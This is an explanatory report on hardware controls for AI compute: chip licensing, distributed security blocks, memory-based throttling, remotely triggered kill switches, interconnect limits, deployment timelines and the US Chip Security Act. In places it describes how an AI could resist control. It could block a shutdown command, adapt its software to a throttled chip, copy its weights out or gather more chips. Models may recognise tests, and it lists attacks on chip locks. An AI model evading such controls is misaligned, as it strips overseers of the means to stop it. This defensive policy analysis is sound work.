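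Some of the parts exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. It could help a guarantee processor recognise workloads, but measuring power is far from controlling a chip inside a sealed box. In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on software that uses existing hardware security features to sign records of how a developer trained a model. These records can support an audit, but a developer can run other software that keeps no record.

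No one has yet run a fairly simple test of the firmware design. A manufacturer could install it on a few hundred chips, let outside researchers attack them, and measure how often valid licences fail and how long chips keep running after being refused a licence. Petrie recommends tests by researchers with no ties to the manufacturers, who might prefer a cheap mechanism that doesn't inconvenience customers. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that existing chips could support licences rests mainly on public documentation.

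### Licensing one cluster

For an on-off licence, a chip needs to know only its own identity and how much work it has done. To limit a cluster, it also has to know which other chips it is working with. RAND's version, called "Fixed Set", would allow fast communication only within a preapproved group. Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could enforce a similar rule with encryption:

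1. The developer declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor sends its part of the list to the authority, which returns a signed approval and the public keys of the approved recipients.
3. The processor creates a new key for encrypting its outgoing data and shares it only with those recipients.

A chip outside the group would receive data it can't read. A developer approved for 5,000 chips could not secretly expand to 50,000. An approval for the larger group could list each chip individually.

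But the developer might train one model across ten separately licensed groups. To prevent this, the licence also has to limit how much data can leave each group. The US Commerce Department has asked for comments on restricting links outside an authorised group to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 for an H100's fastest links. Such slow links were a large obstacle when training required all the chips to exchange data constantly.

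Newer training methods need much less communication. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so the restriction may still slow the largest runs. Nobody has published an analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without also restricting large scientific computations.

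### Licensing one workload

A licence for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training is harder to enforce, because the chips have to add up their work without counting any of it twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations instead of 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed. When data arrives, the processor compares the list attached to it with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip. Chip A then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. For a cluster of a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips normally exchange.

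A developer could still disguise earlier work as new data by stopping a run at the limit, saving the weights and loading them into a new job whose count starts at zero. The guarantee processors could require an auditor to confirm where large files came from, or hold each file for a set time before use. If a licence capped runs at 10^26 FLOP and new data were held for three months, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 this way. But the hold would also delay honest developers who want to train on last week's data. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of data in without an explanation and keep a running total.

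Licensing only one type of work, such as inference but not training, is harder still, because on a single chip both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The developer could declare every step of the computation, and the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample to check that the chip had done those steps. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about 1/192 of a modern AI chip's computing power. If it rechecked one step in 192 at random, a developer that falsified 1,000 steps would escape detection about 0.5% of the time.

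Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of descriptions a second, so the records for 100,000 chips would grow by a gigabyte a second. The guarantee processors would have to summarise these records as they arrived, without losing the details relevant to the rule. For many models, the input also determines which parts of the model run, so the developer can't declare every step in advance. Petrie and Aarne think the most valuable research goal is checking the steps as they happen, which they say needs substantial work.

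A licence could avoid some of these problems by approving one specific job. The authority could sign the fingerprint of a particular model and its safeguards, and the chips would run only that combination. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Knight (2024) quotes CNAS's Tim Fist on a related rule that would let a developer deploy a model only after it had scored above a threshold on a safety test. The hardware could confirm that the test took place and what the score was. Reviewers would still have to allow for models that recognise when they are being tested.

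Even perfect records would not show what someone intends to do with a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The calculation is the same whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

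## Off-switches and throttles built into the chip's circuits

The firmware design checks the licence in one place on the chip, as would the dedicated security module that CNAS proposed. An attacker who gets past that one circuit controls the whole chip. FlexHEG protects the check with a sealed enclosure. In 2025, Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small checks across the chip instead.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

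Petrie calls each of these checks a security block. Every block generates its own random number, receives its own licence and keeps its own allowance. It also does a small job that the chip needs. One block might add numbers, while another reads the first bit of an address and sends data left for a 0 and right for a 1. When a block's allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's results are wrong.

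Petrie's design reverses the advantage that attackers usually have in computer security, where they need only one weakness and the defender has to guard against all of them. An attacker who defeats one block gains almost nothing, since thousands of others still ruin the calculation. The attacker also has to preserve each block's ordinary function, because cutting out the block would break the chip just as an expired licence does.

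Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of unlocking any one block without damaging it, and each attempt is independent. The attack would work on 99.9% of chips with a single block, 37% of chips with 1,000 blocks (0.999^1000), and about one in 22,000 chips with 10,000 blocks.

Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must defeat every block, and in another that defeating most of them would be enough. The number an attacker must defeat depends on how well the chip can work around broken parts. Manufacturers already sell AI chips with a few faulty cores switched off, so an attacker might accept losing some sections. Auditors would therefore have to check that every route for data or calculation passes through several blocks.

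The blocks would use few of a chip's transistors. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

The licences are a bigger burden, because each block needs its own. Each block would send out a 16-byte random number at every renewal, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with several hundred blocks. Owners of isolated data centres may worry that someone could hide stolen secrets in the outgoing data. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, each renewal would take a billion signatures, or about 11,600 a second if licences lasted a day. Computers would have to sign the licences at that rate, though human reviewers could still approve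 the run.

Having so many blocks also gives an honest owner's chip more ways to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that stopped it working, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one such fault, or 1,000 chips in the same cluster. Petrie expects the methods engineers use for a chip's other components to reduce this risk.

### Blocks that don't share a weakness

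The one-in-22,000 figure assumes that each block is a separate problem for the attacker. If all 10,000 blocks had the same design flaw, an attacker who found it once could unlock every chip. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several block designs on each chip.

One variant avoids random numbers, because it is hard to verify that a generator is unpredictable. Instead, the block combines its identity number with a count of the licences it has used. It records the count in antifuses, tiny links that a voltage pulse changes permanently. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses in each block.

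Another variant replaces public-key cryptography, which future quantum computers might break, with AES, a standard cipher that uses a secret 256-bit key shared by the block and the authority. Unlike in the main design, the block then stores a secret, which an attacker could try to extract. If every block has a different key, extracting one key doesn't unlock the other blocks.

A third variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share a secret list of 10,000 random bits. The block requests the bits at 50 randomly chosen positions, and the correct bits serve as the licence. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the next 50 bits, leaving 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations to guess. If the block allowed one guess a second, trying them all would take about a year. That is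 weak protection by cryptographic standards, but these blocks would still work if someone found a way to forge signatures.

These blocks would use monthly licences to reveal their secrets more slowly. The longer period wouldn't normally extend the chip's run-on time, because the chip would stop working as soon as the other blocks' shorter licences expired.

### Who might break them

The design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise from unlocking at least 10,000 chips undetected. Petrie's more ambitious goal is to resist a government that has the chips and doesn't care whether its attack is noticed. That government might also have helped make the chips, or know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography. The table summarises the defences.

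| Class of attack | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | One-time numbers |
| Using only unguarded parts of the chip | An audit of the chip's layout |
| Causing errors during the check | Many separate blocks, checks at random times, and sensors that reset the allowance |
| Altering the circuits | Security circuits placed right beside essential ones, backup counters and enclosures |
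| Extracting secrets | Storing only public keys, or a different secret in each block |
| Sabotaging the design or the factory | Audits of the design, and close examination of a sample of finished chips |
| Breaking the cryptography | Several algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies a weakness in this approach. The blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A FlexHEG enclosure is easier to strengthen but creates a single point of failure. The two approaches could be combined, but the combination would have the cooling and repair problems that enclosures cause.

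Petrie's case is more convincing for large numbers of chips than for one. A laboratory with months to spend and chips to waste might unlock a few, but repeating delicate work on thousands of blocks in each of 10,000 chips is a much bigger task. The case is weakest against a government that helped design the chips, since it could have added a flaw that the auditors didn't recognise.

All of this is still a paper design. Petrie reports no prototype or simulation, so the overhead figures are estimates based on the sizes of published circuits. Petrie and Peter Drotos have since published a *Security Block Architecture* on the code-sharing site GitHub.

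Building the blocks into chips would take the cooperation of the leading chip designers, and NVIDIA, the largest, objects. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from NVIDIA, argues that built-in kill switches "create single points of failure" that attackers could exploit. Using thousands of blocks partly answers this objection, because no single circuit unlocks the chip, but it doesn't protect against theft of the authority's signing key. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the user controls, but an off-switch that works against the owner's wishes is neither optional nor controlled by the user, so adoption would probably require a law or pressure from large customers.

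### Slowing a chip through its memory

In July 2026, researchers at Princeton University published *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, which describes a way to make a chip slower at AI work without stopping it. The method restricts the chip's access to data, since even a very fast processor has to wait for the data it needs.

An AI chip keeps most of its data in a large main memory. A smaller and faster store on the chip, the L2 cache, holds copies of data that the cores have used recently. Each core also has a small store of its own, which engineers call shared memory because many calculations within the core share it. The Princeton design has four controls:

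- **L2 size.** The cache normally has 16 places where it can put a given piece of data. The control can reduce this to two, which makes the usable cache an eighth of its normal size.
- **L2 delay.** The control holds each request for a set time before the cache deals with it.
- **L2 bandwidth.** The control limits how often the cache can send data back.
- **Shared-memory access.** A core can normally read from 32 sections of its shared memory at once. The control can reduce this to four.

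The researchers tested the controls in AccelSim, a program that simulates a graphics chip one clock cycle at a time. They modelled Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and used inference calculations from the language models DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Haiyue Ma, the study's lead author, writes in an undated blog post that an AI agent may get access to outside tools during inference, and that inference is cheaper and easier for an attacker to run than training.

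The table gives the performance lost at the strongest setting, which cuts the resource to an eighth or multiplies the delay by eight. At an 80% loss, the calculation takes five times as long.

| Control | Loss when processing a prompt | Loss when generating a reply |
|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% |

### Why prompts and replies respond differently

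A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous ones.

During prefill, the chip can load some weights and use them on thousands of tokens. The study's main prefill test processed 4,096 tokens together, while its decode test processed 128, one for each of 128 requests. The chip therefore did 32 times as much arithmetic with each weight in prefill as in decode.

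Prefill uses the same data repeatedly, so shrinking the cache forces the chip to keep fetching that data from main memory. Longer memory delays matter little because the chip has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits. Decode reuses much less data, so a smaller cache hardly affects it. But it has little arithmetic to do during the wait, so longer delays slow it almost directly. In tests that varied the number of tokens processed together, the most effective control changed somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

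An operator who picks the wrong control may slow a request very little. If a request normally spends 10% of its time on prefill and 90% on decode, the strongest delay setting would make it take 4.6 times as long (0.1 ÷ 0.97 + 0.9 ÷ 0.2), but the smallest cache would make it take only 1.4 times as long. For an agent that reads long files and writes short commands, the smallest cache could cause the larger slowdown. If the operator doesn't know what an agent is doing, it would be safer to use both controls.

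If two controls acted independently, their effects would multiply, so two that each halved performance would together leave a quarter of it. Most pairs in the study left more performance than multiplying would predict, because both controls restricted the same part of the system. A few pairs left less. In prefill, for example, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory reduces performance more than it would with a full-sized cache.

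### Cost, speed and side effects

The researchers measured the added hardware in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The L2 size control adds 5,120, the bandwidth control 10,400 and the delay control 10,680, while the shared-memory control adds none. These numbers are negligible for a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The researchers kept them low by adapting existing mechanisms, such as one that Intel uses to divide a processor's cache among programs.

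The controls switch in one clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. At the strongest setting, this took about 5,000 cycles for shared-memory access, 5,000 to 7,000 for L2 bandwidth and 80,000 for L2 size, or about 4 to 57 microseconds at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second. The study gives roughly 50 milliseconds for the slowest case, which appears to be a mistake. The size control is slower because old data stays usable until new data replaces it. The researchers couldn't measure the delay control in the same way because its effect on decode built up towards the end of each calculation.

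The researchers also ran six programs that don't use language models, including scientific and graphics software. The memory controls slowed these programs much less than they slowed the AI calculations, except for one physics-style simulation that relies on shared memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. Slowing the chip's internal network cut prefill performance by 87%, more than any of the four chosen controls, but the researchers rejected it because it is less selective.

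The controls can single out AI workloads, but can't separate dangerous ones from harmless ones. The L2 controls affect the whole chip, so they would slow a harmless chatbot along with an agent that is attacking someone. The shared-memory control could apply to individual cores, which would help if the operator knew which cores the agent was using.

### What the simulation leaves open

The researchers simulated the main calculations separately and added up the times instead of running a complete AI service, so their totals leave out smaller operations. They simulated only the A100 but expect similar results on newer chips. They didn't test training or the coordination of many chips.

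The results may overstate how much the delay control would slow agents with long histories. In decode, the model's attention step, which looks back over earlier tokens, was much less sensitive to L2 delay than the rest of the calculation. This had little effect in the tests because histories had at most 4,096 tokens and attention took a small share of the time. Agents often work with far longer histories, so attention would take a larger share and the slowdown might be less than 80%.

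An AI might also rewrite its software to suit the restricted chip. The researchers think it would gain little, because the software they used already adapts to the available hardware, but they didn't have an AI try this. The AI could switch to a smaller model, which they regard as a success because the system would then be less capable.

The design assumes that neither an AI nor a human attacker can alter the circuits. This is reasonable when the threat is an AI that has taken over the software in a guarded data centre, but not when chips have been stolen, which is the problem Petrie's blocks are meant to solve.

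Some of the circuits have gone beyond simulation. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, develops the shared-memory control in the kind of code engineers use to design chips. Nobody has reported manufacturing the circuit.

### Sending the signal

The Princeton study leaves detecting dangerous behaviour and designing the trigger to other researchers. It suggests that the chip might one day recognise such behaviour itself, which would take advances in understanding how models work. Otherwise, a trusted outside authority would send a command that the chip could verify.

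*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a module that receives a 64-byte message from an outside monitor, checks it with a secret key and a counter that rejects repeated messages, and then slows or disables the chip. Forzani, who also co-authored the throttling study, verified the module in circuit code for two graphics-chip designs. Checking a message takes about 1,376 cycles, or one microsecond at the A100's speed.

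An AI that controls the computer might block the command before it reaches the chip. Forzani tried hiding the command in ordinary-looking sentences that the model would process, but found that statistical analysis could detect them. A chip could instead slow down whenever its licence ran out, which would avoid the need for secrecy. RAND has proposed cutting unlicensed chips to 1% of their performance, and the Princeton controls could provide intermediate speeds.

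Even a perfect trigger is useless if the monitoring misses the attack, as Anthropic's often did in tests.

### When to slow and when to stop

Slowing a chip is easier to justify on weak evidence than stopping it, because a false alarm does less damage. In a hypothetical case, wrongly stopping a system costs $1 million and wrongly slowing it costs $100,000. A real attack would do $20 million of damage, of which stopping the system would prevent $18 million and slowing it would prevent $12 million.

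- Slowing is better than doing nothing if 12p > 0.1(1 − p), which is true when p is above 0.8%.
- Stopping is better than slowing if 18p − (1 − p) > 12p − 0.1(1 − p), which is true when p is above 13%.

So the operator should slow the system if the probability is between 0.8% and 13%, and stop it if it is above 13%. During the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to investigate an alarm, a model running at a fifth of its normal speed would do only six minutes' worth of computation.

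Slowing the chip helps much less against harm that doesn't depend on the model's speed. An 800-gigabyte file of weights takes about 11 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, however slowly the AI chip runs. An agent's tools often run on ordinary processors, which the throttle doesn't affect. If a task takes an hour and half of that is spent waiting for tools, a fivefold slowdown of the model makes it take three hours instead of five. An agent that can obtain five times as many chips could recover all the lost output.

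If slowing prevented only $2 million of the damage in the example, it would be the best choice only when p was between 4.8% and 5.3%. An operator who suspects that someone is stealing weights should therefore stop the system or cut its connections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when inspectors can't rule out a violation.

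### Limits on the links between chips

An authority could limit the links between chips, as in RAND's Fixed Set, instead of slowing the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five included such limits and four included kill switches.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a throttle that an inspector could check by looking at the networking equipment. A physical switch would let each group of chips, or "pod", exchange data with the rest of the data centre at either a standard 400 gigabits a second or only 1 megabit a second. At the lower speed, pods of around a hundred chips might be small enough to prevent large training runs.

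The limit affects training much more than inference. Suppose each pod holds a copy of the 400-billion-parameter model. At 4 bytes per token, a 1-megabit-per-second link could carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough to send replies to roughly 600 users at 50 tokens per second each. To train the model together, the pods would have to exchange updates of about 800 gigabytes. One exchange would take 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, but 74 days at 1 megabit per second.

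The US Commerce Department sought comments on the higher limit of 1 gigabyte a second, which is much less secure. At that speed, the pods would take just over 13 minutes to exchange updates. The run would take about 80 times as long if they had to do this after every ten-second training step, but just 16% longer with a method that required it only every 500 steps. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore expect modest benefits in the near term, which may shrink rapidly as such methods improve.

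Pod size also matters because, with this kind of training, each pod normally has to hold the whole model and the working data for adjusting it, which takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter. For the example model, that is 6.4 terabytes, the combined memory of 80 H100s. Pods of 50 chips would therefore be a serious obstacle even if their outside links were fairly fast, though developers could train smaller models or use memory more efficiently. Very small pods would also restrict inference with large models.

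A regulator could enforce the limit in the chips themselves or in the equipment that connects them, such as the network cards that Petrie and Aarne considered for their guarantee processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes an adjustable limit, in which chips regularly check how many others they may connect to. If the authority lowered the cap, the chips would restrict or end the extra connections. Lowering it from 50,000 chips to 100 could halt a frontier training run while each group of 100 continued to serve users. The chips would also have to detect unauthorised changes to the cap and stop working if they found any.

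## How soon the hardware could exist and how many chips it would cover

The licences, throttles and off-switches described so far exist as papers, simulations and circuit code. Before a law can rely on them, chip designers have to build them into new chips, and customers have to buy those chips in large numbers.

### How ready each mechanism is

In April 2026 Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rated how close such mechanisms are to use. For *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari collected the hardware proposals in the policy literature from 2022 to 2026, merged the ones that overlapped, and ended up with 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor chips, six verify what a developer claims, and seven enforce rules. The four-point scale is adapted from the "technology readiness levels" that engineers use:

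- **Currently deployable:** a working prototype or product exists.
- **Near-term:** it needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** it is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- **Speculative:** it is a concept without a clear way to build it.

Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The enforcement mechanisms came out as follows.

| Enforcement mechanism | Rating |
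|---|---|
| Cloud providers refuse or suspend customers | Currently deployable |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment limits; near-term for full control of production |
| Compute licensing | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D if the hardware enforces it |
| Limits on the links between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
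| Off-switches in the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D; speculative politically |

Officials or companies can do everything in the top category without changing the chip. Licensing and link limits are each rated two steps lower if the chip has to enforce them. Joint approval of training runs is also rated speculative.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are among the least mature. A national regulator can use cloud records and customer checks, but rival governments can't rely on each other's cloud companies. They would want chips that count their own operations, proof of how a model was trained, and off-switches, all of which still require R&D. But site inspections and power monitoring also rate highly for treaties, and inspectors could start using both now. So a treaty could begin with inspectors counting chips and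 add off-switches later.

The ratings come from one author's review of published work, without a panel of experts. Chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than they have disclosed. The ranking of the mechanisms is probably more reliable than the category assigned to any one of them.

### From a design to most of the world's chips

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop an on-chip mechanism, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. The total is five and a half to eight years. If the firms started in January 2027, the first chips with the mechanism would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

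AI agents may now shorten the design work, but they can do less to speed up chip manufacturing or the replacement of old chips. Firmware licensing could arrive sooner because it doesn't need new chips.

There may also be a deadline, because a government can impose a switch on nearly all new chips only while a few companies make them. Ansari sketches a pessimistic scenario in which this leverage erodes by about 2032 and an optimistic one in which it lasts until about 2036. These dates are more illustrations than forecasts, but if they are roughly right, a programme that takes eight years could finish after the leverage has gone.

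### The chips without a switch

The share of compute that a switch would miss is easy to estimate. Suppose that installed compute grows by a factor g each year, that every new chip carries the switch from a certain date, and that nobody retires an old chip. After t years:

older chips' share of compute = g^(−t)

If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year (g = 2.5), the older chips' share falls to 16% after two years (1 ÷ 2.5^2). Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the past year, which gives a share of 15%.

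| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.6-fold a year | 38% | 15% | 2.2% |
| Growth of 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 2.6% |
| Growth slows to 1.5-fold a year | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| Growth of 2.6-fold, but 10% of new compute never has the switch | 45% | 23% | 12% |

Four years is a reasonable estimate for wide deployment if the AI boom continues and almost every new chip has the switch. If the boom slows, older chips will remain important for much longer.

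The old chips' share shrinks only because total compute grows, and the chips themselves keep working. Suppose the world's AI chips today are equivalent to 20 million H100s, a round number for illustration, and every chip sold from tomorrow has a switch. In four years the old chips would provide 2.2% of all compute, but they would still be equivalent to 20 million H100s. Someone who gathered 1% of them could finish the 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP training run from the earlier examples in 22 days. If owners retired a tenth of the old chips each year, the equivalent of about 13 million H100s would be left after four years.

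By then, a training run of that size would probably be well behind the frontier. The chips the hardware doesn't cover matter more for abilities that are already dangerous and will later take little compute to develop, and for agents that need chips to run on.

Delay makes the problem much worse, because the stock of chips without a switch grows until the first chip with one goes on sale. If that stock grows 2.6-fold a year, 20 million chips would become 84 million after 18 months of development and more than 900 million after four years. Growth may well slow before then, but this is still a strong argument for introducing an imperfect switch early. A chip made without a switch may never get one unless its owner accepts a firmware update.

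### What today's chips can already do

An H100 already has several of the parts. Nvidia burns secret keys into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature (secure boot). It can also sign a report on its configuration for someone else to verify (attestation). It has a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to hide a customer's data even from the machine's owner. Its performance counters track operations and data traffic.

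Nvidia designed these features so that cloud customers could share hardware safely. Ansari quotes a RAND finding that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". At the time of Ansari's review, the protected environment also didn't support work spread over several chips, so it could help prove the result of a small safety test but not what happened in a frontier training run.

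Similar protections on ordinary processors have a poor record. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's version by measuring side effects of the processor's calculations or disturbing its voltage. Some weaknesses are also hard to fix, because a manufacturer can't replace an outdated cipher built into the circuits without replacing the chip.

Ansari has a related doubt about Petrie's security blocks, which are supposed to need fewer than 40,000 transistors each. The blocks would need extra circuitry to hide their secrets from someone measuring their power use and to detect deliberate voltage disturbances. Even if the blocks tripled in size, 10,000 of them would use only about 1.5% of an H100's transistors, so the added design work may be a bigger obstacle than the space.

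Perfect protection may not be necessary. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker:

- **Companies avoiding a rule** would mostly attack the software, and properly enforced secure boot can stop much of that.
- **Well-funded private groups** could also attack the hardware, though only on selected chips.
- **Governments** could rewire individual chips under a microscope, but could do more damage by planting a flaw during design or manufacture.

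Ansari argues that, against the first two, the hardware only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Against a government, it should be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear material. This standard is sensible for a treaty, because the other members can respond to a violation. For a kill switch, it has the same weakness as seals on an enclosure, which reveal tampering but don't prevent it.

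### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is closer to deployment than a switch. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, couldn't reply in less than 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away, but never closer. Congestion therefore causes false alarms, but it doesn't help smugglers make a distant chip seem nearby.

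Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could use an ordinary computer near a landmark server to answer in the chip's place.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a chip that stays in an approved data centre can run work for a customer anywhere in the world. For a kill switch, the main benefit of knowing the location would be that an authority could identify which data centre to contact and whose laws apply.

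### The US Chip Security Act

A US bill could soon require some form of chip tracking. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text the day before.

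Congress has loosened the requirement over time. In August 2025, a version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) required exported chips to have a mechanism that "permits location verification". Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the House defence bill in June, requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". The Commerce Secretary could choose on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, location checks through landmark servers, or another method that works. Negotiations continued after June, so the final terms may differ.

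Under the June version, the Secretary would report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and put the requirement into force within a year. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, chips exported from about the end of 2027 would need one of these mechanisms. A year is too short to design a new chip, and the first rules could use only techniques that were feasible when the law passed.

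Huizenga's amendment would not create a kill switch. It does not direct the Secretary to require anything that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area). It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the rules to chips in the United States, so the chips that American developers use there would be unaffected.

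The law could still make a switch easier to introduce later. The Secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which a licensing authority would also need. Within two years, and then every year for three more years, the Secretary would have to assess possible improvements, including ways to prevent tampering, and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. That estimate would help show whether the improvements meet Ansari's standard that cheating should cost more than complying. The Secretary could then take up to two years to require the improvements, so the first might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

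Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these deadlines are far too long and that inspections are optional and need not be random. Rehman has no legal training and read the March version, but the June text has the same gap. A company that knows when an inspector is coming has time to borrow chips to fill empty racks.

The industry objects that the technology isn't ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, so his account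 is weak evidence on its own, but it fits Brass and Aarne's estimate. The bill also allows audits, which need no new technology.

### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was involved in smuggling Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times. The company denies wrongdoing. Ansari cites an assessment that chip smuggling is fairly small and insignificant. But as with old chips, a small share could still be enough for a frontier project. If companies sold 10 million AI chips in a year and smugglers diverted 1% of them, those 100,000 chips could form two clusters of the size in the earlier examples.

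A location check would reveal some of this smuggling but wouldn't stop the chips from working. Their new owner could disconnect them from the internet, and the authority would know only that they had stopped responding. An expiring licence would eventually disable them, but a front company could keep renewing it for chips it had already sent abroad, so the two measures would work best together. Brass and Aarne describe one such combination, called region locking, in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location.

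An American rule would not put a switch in chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. If such chips supplied 10% of new compute, the uncovered share would never fall below 10%. After four years it would be 12%, compared with 2.2% if every new chip had the switch (last row of the coverage table).

Experts disagree about how fast China's share could grow. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key parts of chipmaking and another that some of its chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. In a game-theoretic study also in the review, Yoon and colleagues find that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's own development.

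The same could happen with switches, because buyers who distrust remotely controlled chips would have a reason to choose chips without them. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence bill, would push Chinese buyers further toward chips without switches by blocking sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. That would keep powerful chips out of China in the short run, but fewer of the chips there could ever carry an American switch. Covering nearly all new chips would require China's agreement.

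### Who would pay

Landmark servers cost almost nothing by the industry's standards, but a switch could be expensive if it slowed the chip. At the median rental price of August 2026, 100,000 H100s could earn about $3 billion a year, so losing 1% of their performance would cost their owner about $30 million a year. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for encrypting a chip's data ranged from 0.5% to 11% of its computing power, depending on which connections the designer protected. Design, testing and repair would add further costs, which Ansari does not estimate.

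Chip designers would pay for development first, then try to pass the cost on to customers. This would be easiest while demand is high and every competitor has to follow the same rule. It would be much harder if customers could buy a similar foreign chip without the switch.

To deal with this risk, Huizenga's amendment would require the Commerce Department to study the costs and develop incentives for companies to adopt the mechanisms. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness, they conflicted with national security interests, and existing export powers couldn't deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Using the waiver would protect American sales but reduce the number of chips the rules cover.

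A government that wanted switches sooner could fund the research and the first production runs, or buy only chips with switches for its own data centres. Taxpayers would then bear some of the cost, which seems fair because the switches mainly protect people other than the chips' owners.

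## Cutting a data centre's power or network, and reaching every copy

It will be years before most AI chips have a built-in switch. Until then, anyone who wants to stop an AI system has to change passwords, disconnect network cables or turn off the power. These methods are enough when the people running the system cooperate and know where it is. They work much less well if nobody has traced the system, the operator won't act, or the model has already spread to other computers.

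### Six steps, from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the available responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the end.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
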